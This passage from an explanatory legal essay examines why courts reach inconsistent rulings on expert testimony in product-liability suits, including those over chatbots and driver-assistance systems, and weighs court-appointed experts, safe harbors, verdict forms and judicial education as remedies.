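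The courts that excluded the experts disagreed on what should happen next. In Philadelphia and Cincinnati the cases could go to a jury, since the experts could still call the design defective and jurors could work out for themselves what had happened. In Denver the company won without a trial.

Sig Sauer appealed the Georgia verdict to the Eleventh Circuit, which will also decide Tesla's appeal in *Benavides*. In *Riley v. Tesla* (2025), that court upheld the exclusion of a battery expert who criticized a Tesla's design without sufficient facts or any generally accepted standard. Tesla could make a similar argument against the testimony on driver training that Judge Bloom admitted from Cummings but not from Moore.

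### How opposite rulings survive without legal error

Each of these rulings could be legally correct, because *Joiner* gives trial judges a range of acceptable choices about experts. Judges have similar freedom to exclude a technical standard that might mislead jurors, and jurors have even more freedom in deciding what is reasonable.

Together, these freedoms can lead to different results in identical cases. Suppose ten people sue over the same chatbot design with the same evidence. Each judge has a 55 percent chance of admitting the main expert, without whom the plaintiff loses, and a jury that hears the expert finds a defect half the time. On average, two or three plaintiffs would win, and there would be about a 4 percent chance that all ten cases ended the same way. An appeals court could review all ten records and find no error to correct.

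Many lawyers would reply that the word "reasonable" exists so that people can judge each case on its facts. A careful speed on an empty highway is careless outside a school, so a rule that treated the two the same would be consistent but bad. Hurwitz and Lu argue that tort law is committed to judging cases this way, which is why courts won't let engineers or standards bodies decide liability for them.

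Case-by-case judgment is a good defense of inconsistent rulings when the facts differ, but it doesn't cover the Sig Sauer cases, where courts ruled differently on comparable expert opinions about the same company's guns. Judges in the social media cases also disagreed about the same endless feed. Someone can value case-by-case judgment and still object when the result depends on which judge hears the case.

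Differences between juries are easier to defend as a reflection of community values in a case about a hole in a local sidewalk than in one about a language model that behaves the same way in every state. The company can't easily build a different model for each courthouse, so it has to guess which jury it will face.

None of the studies directly measures how much rulings depend on the judge. An experiment could give many judges the same expert report and motion and count how often their rulings agreed. Until someone does this for AI testimony, the evidence consists of averages and a few natural comparisons.

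### Court-appointed experts

When a federal judge appoints a neutral expert under Rule 706, both sides can question that expert and still call their own. In civil cases, they usually share the appointed expert's fee. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about a fifth of the responding judges had ever appointed one.

The best-known successful use of court-appointed experts came in the lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who oversaw the federal cases, appointed four scientists to review the evidence that implants caused connective tissue disease. They reported two years later that the research did not support the claim. Because the question was common to thousands of suits, other judges could rely on the same report.

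A panel in the ChatGPT cases could similarly test whether a given safeguard reduces harmful replies, and one in the social media cases could test whether infinite scroll affects users when the posts stay the same. California judges can appoint experts too, so a state judge and a federal judge could in principle choose the same people. But the implant panel's question had a scientific answer. If a panel measured a failure rate of 9 percent, someone else would still have to decide whether that rate is reasonable.

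### Shared standards and safe harbors

A technical standard with numbers in it could narrow these arguments. If every expert tested a chatbot on the same conversations and graded the answers the same way, two juries would at least hear comparable results. Most existing AI standards, including the NIST and ISO frameworks cited in Colorado's 2024 act, have no such numbers.

Legislators can give a standard legal force through a safe harbor, which protects companies that comply. Texas presumes that a carmaker isn't liable for a design risk if the car met the federal safety standard for it, but plaintiffs can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public. In *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), the experts therefore argued about whether a standard was "adequate" instead of whether the car was "defective". A Texas appeals court accepted that the plaintiffs' evidence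 had overcome the presumption.

Under a conclusive safe harbor, meeting the standard settles liability. Michigan once barred most injury claims over drugs that federal regulators had approved, so every court in the state applied the same rule. The law also left injured patients without a claim even if the approved design or warning was poor, and legislators repealed it in 2023.

Federal law can produce one answer for the whole country. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a suit over a car without a driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. Hurwitz and Lu note that AI companies could make the same argument if a regulator approved several acceptable designs. The resulting national rule would be only as good as the regulator's choices, and any mistake would apply everywhere.

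### Jury instructions and the judges' manual

Another general definition of "reasonable care" would settle little, but a new, narrower pattern instruction could be useful. For example, it could tell jurors that an AI standard is evidence of what was feasible, and that violating it does not by itself mean a company was careless. Judges already give similar limiting instructions in other product cases.

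Detailed verdict forms might help more. Rule 49 lets a federal judge ask jurors for a written finding on each issue. If the *Benavides* jurors had answered separately about road limits, driver monitoring and emergency braking, other carmakers would know which of the three had persuaded the jury. But lawyers often resist detailed forms because each extra question is another chance for an inconsistent answer.

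Better information might also reduce the differences between judges. Cheng and Yoon suggested that researchers should study how to educate judges about science instead of continuing to compare *Frye* with *Daubert*. The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which federal judges use as a guide, came out at the end of 2025 and includes a chapter on artificial intelligence. A judge who reads it should be better able to ask how an expert tested a model and whether the test resembled real use. The manual isn't binding, and judges can't use it to determine how much risk the law allows.

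Capra's committee doubted this approach when it rejected a best-practices manual for forensic evidence. It noted that most courts had not changed their precedents after two major scientific reports criticized forensic methods, and it expected controversy over what such a manual should contain. The *Reference Manual* has already faced such a controversy, in which the Federal Judicial Center removed the new edition's chapter on climate science in February 2026 after Republican state attorneys general complained that it was biased.
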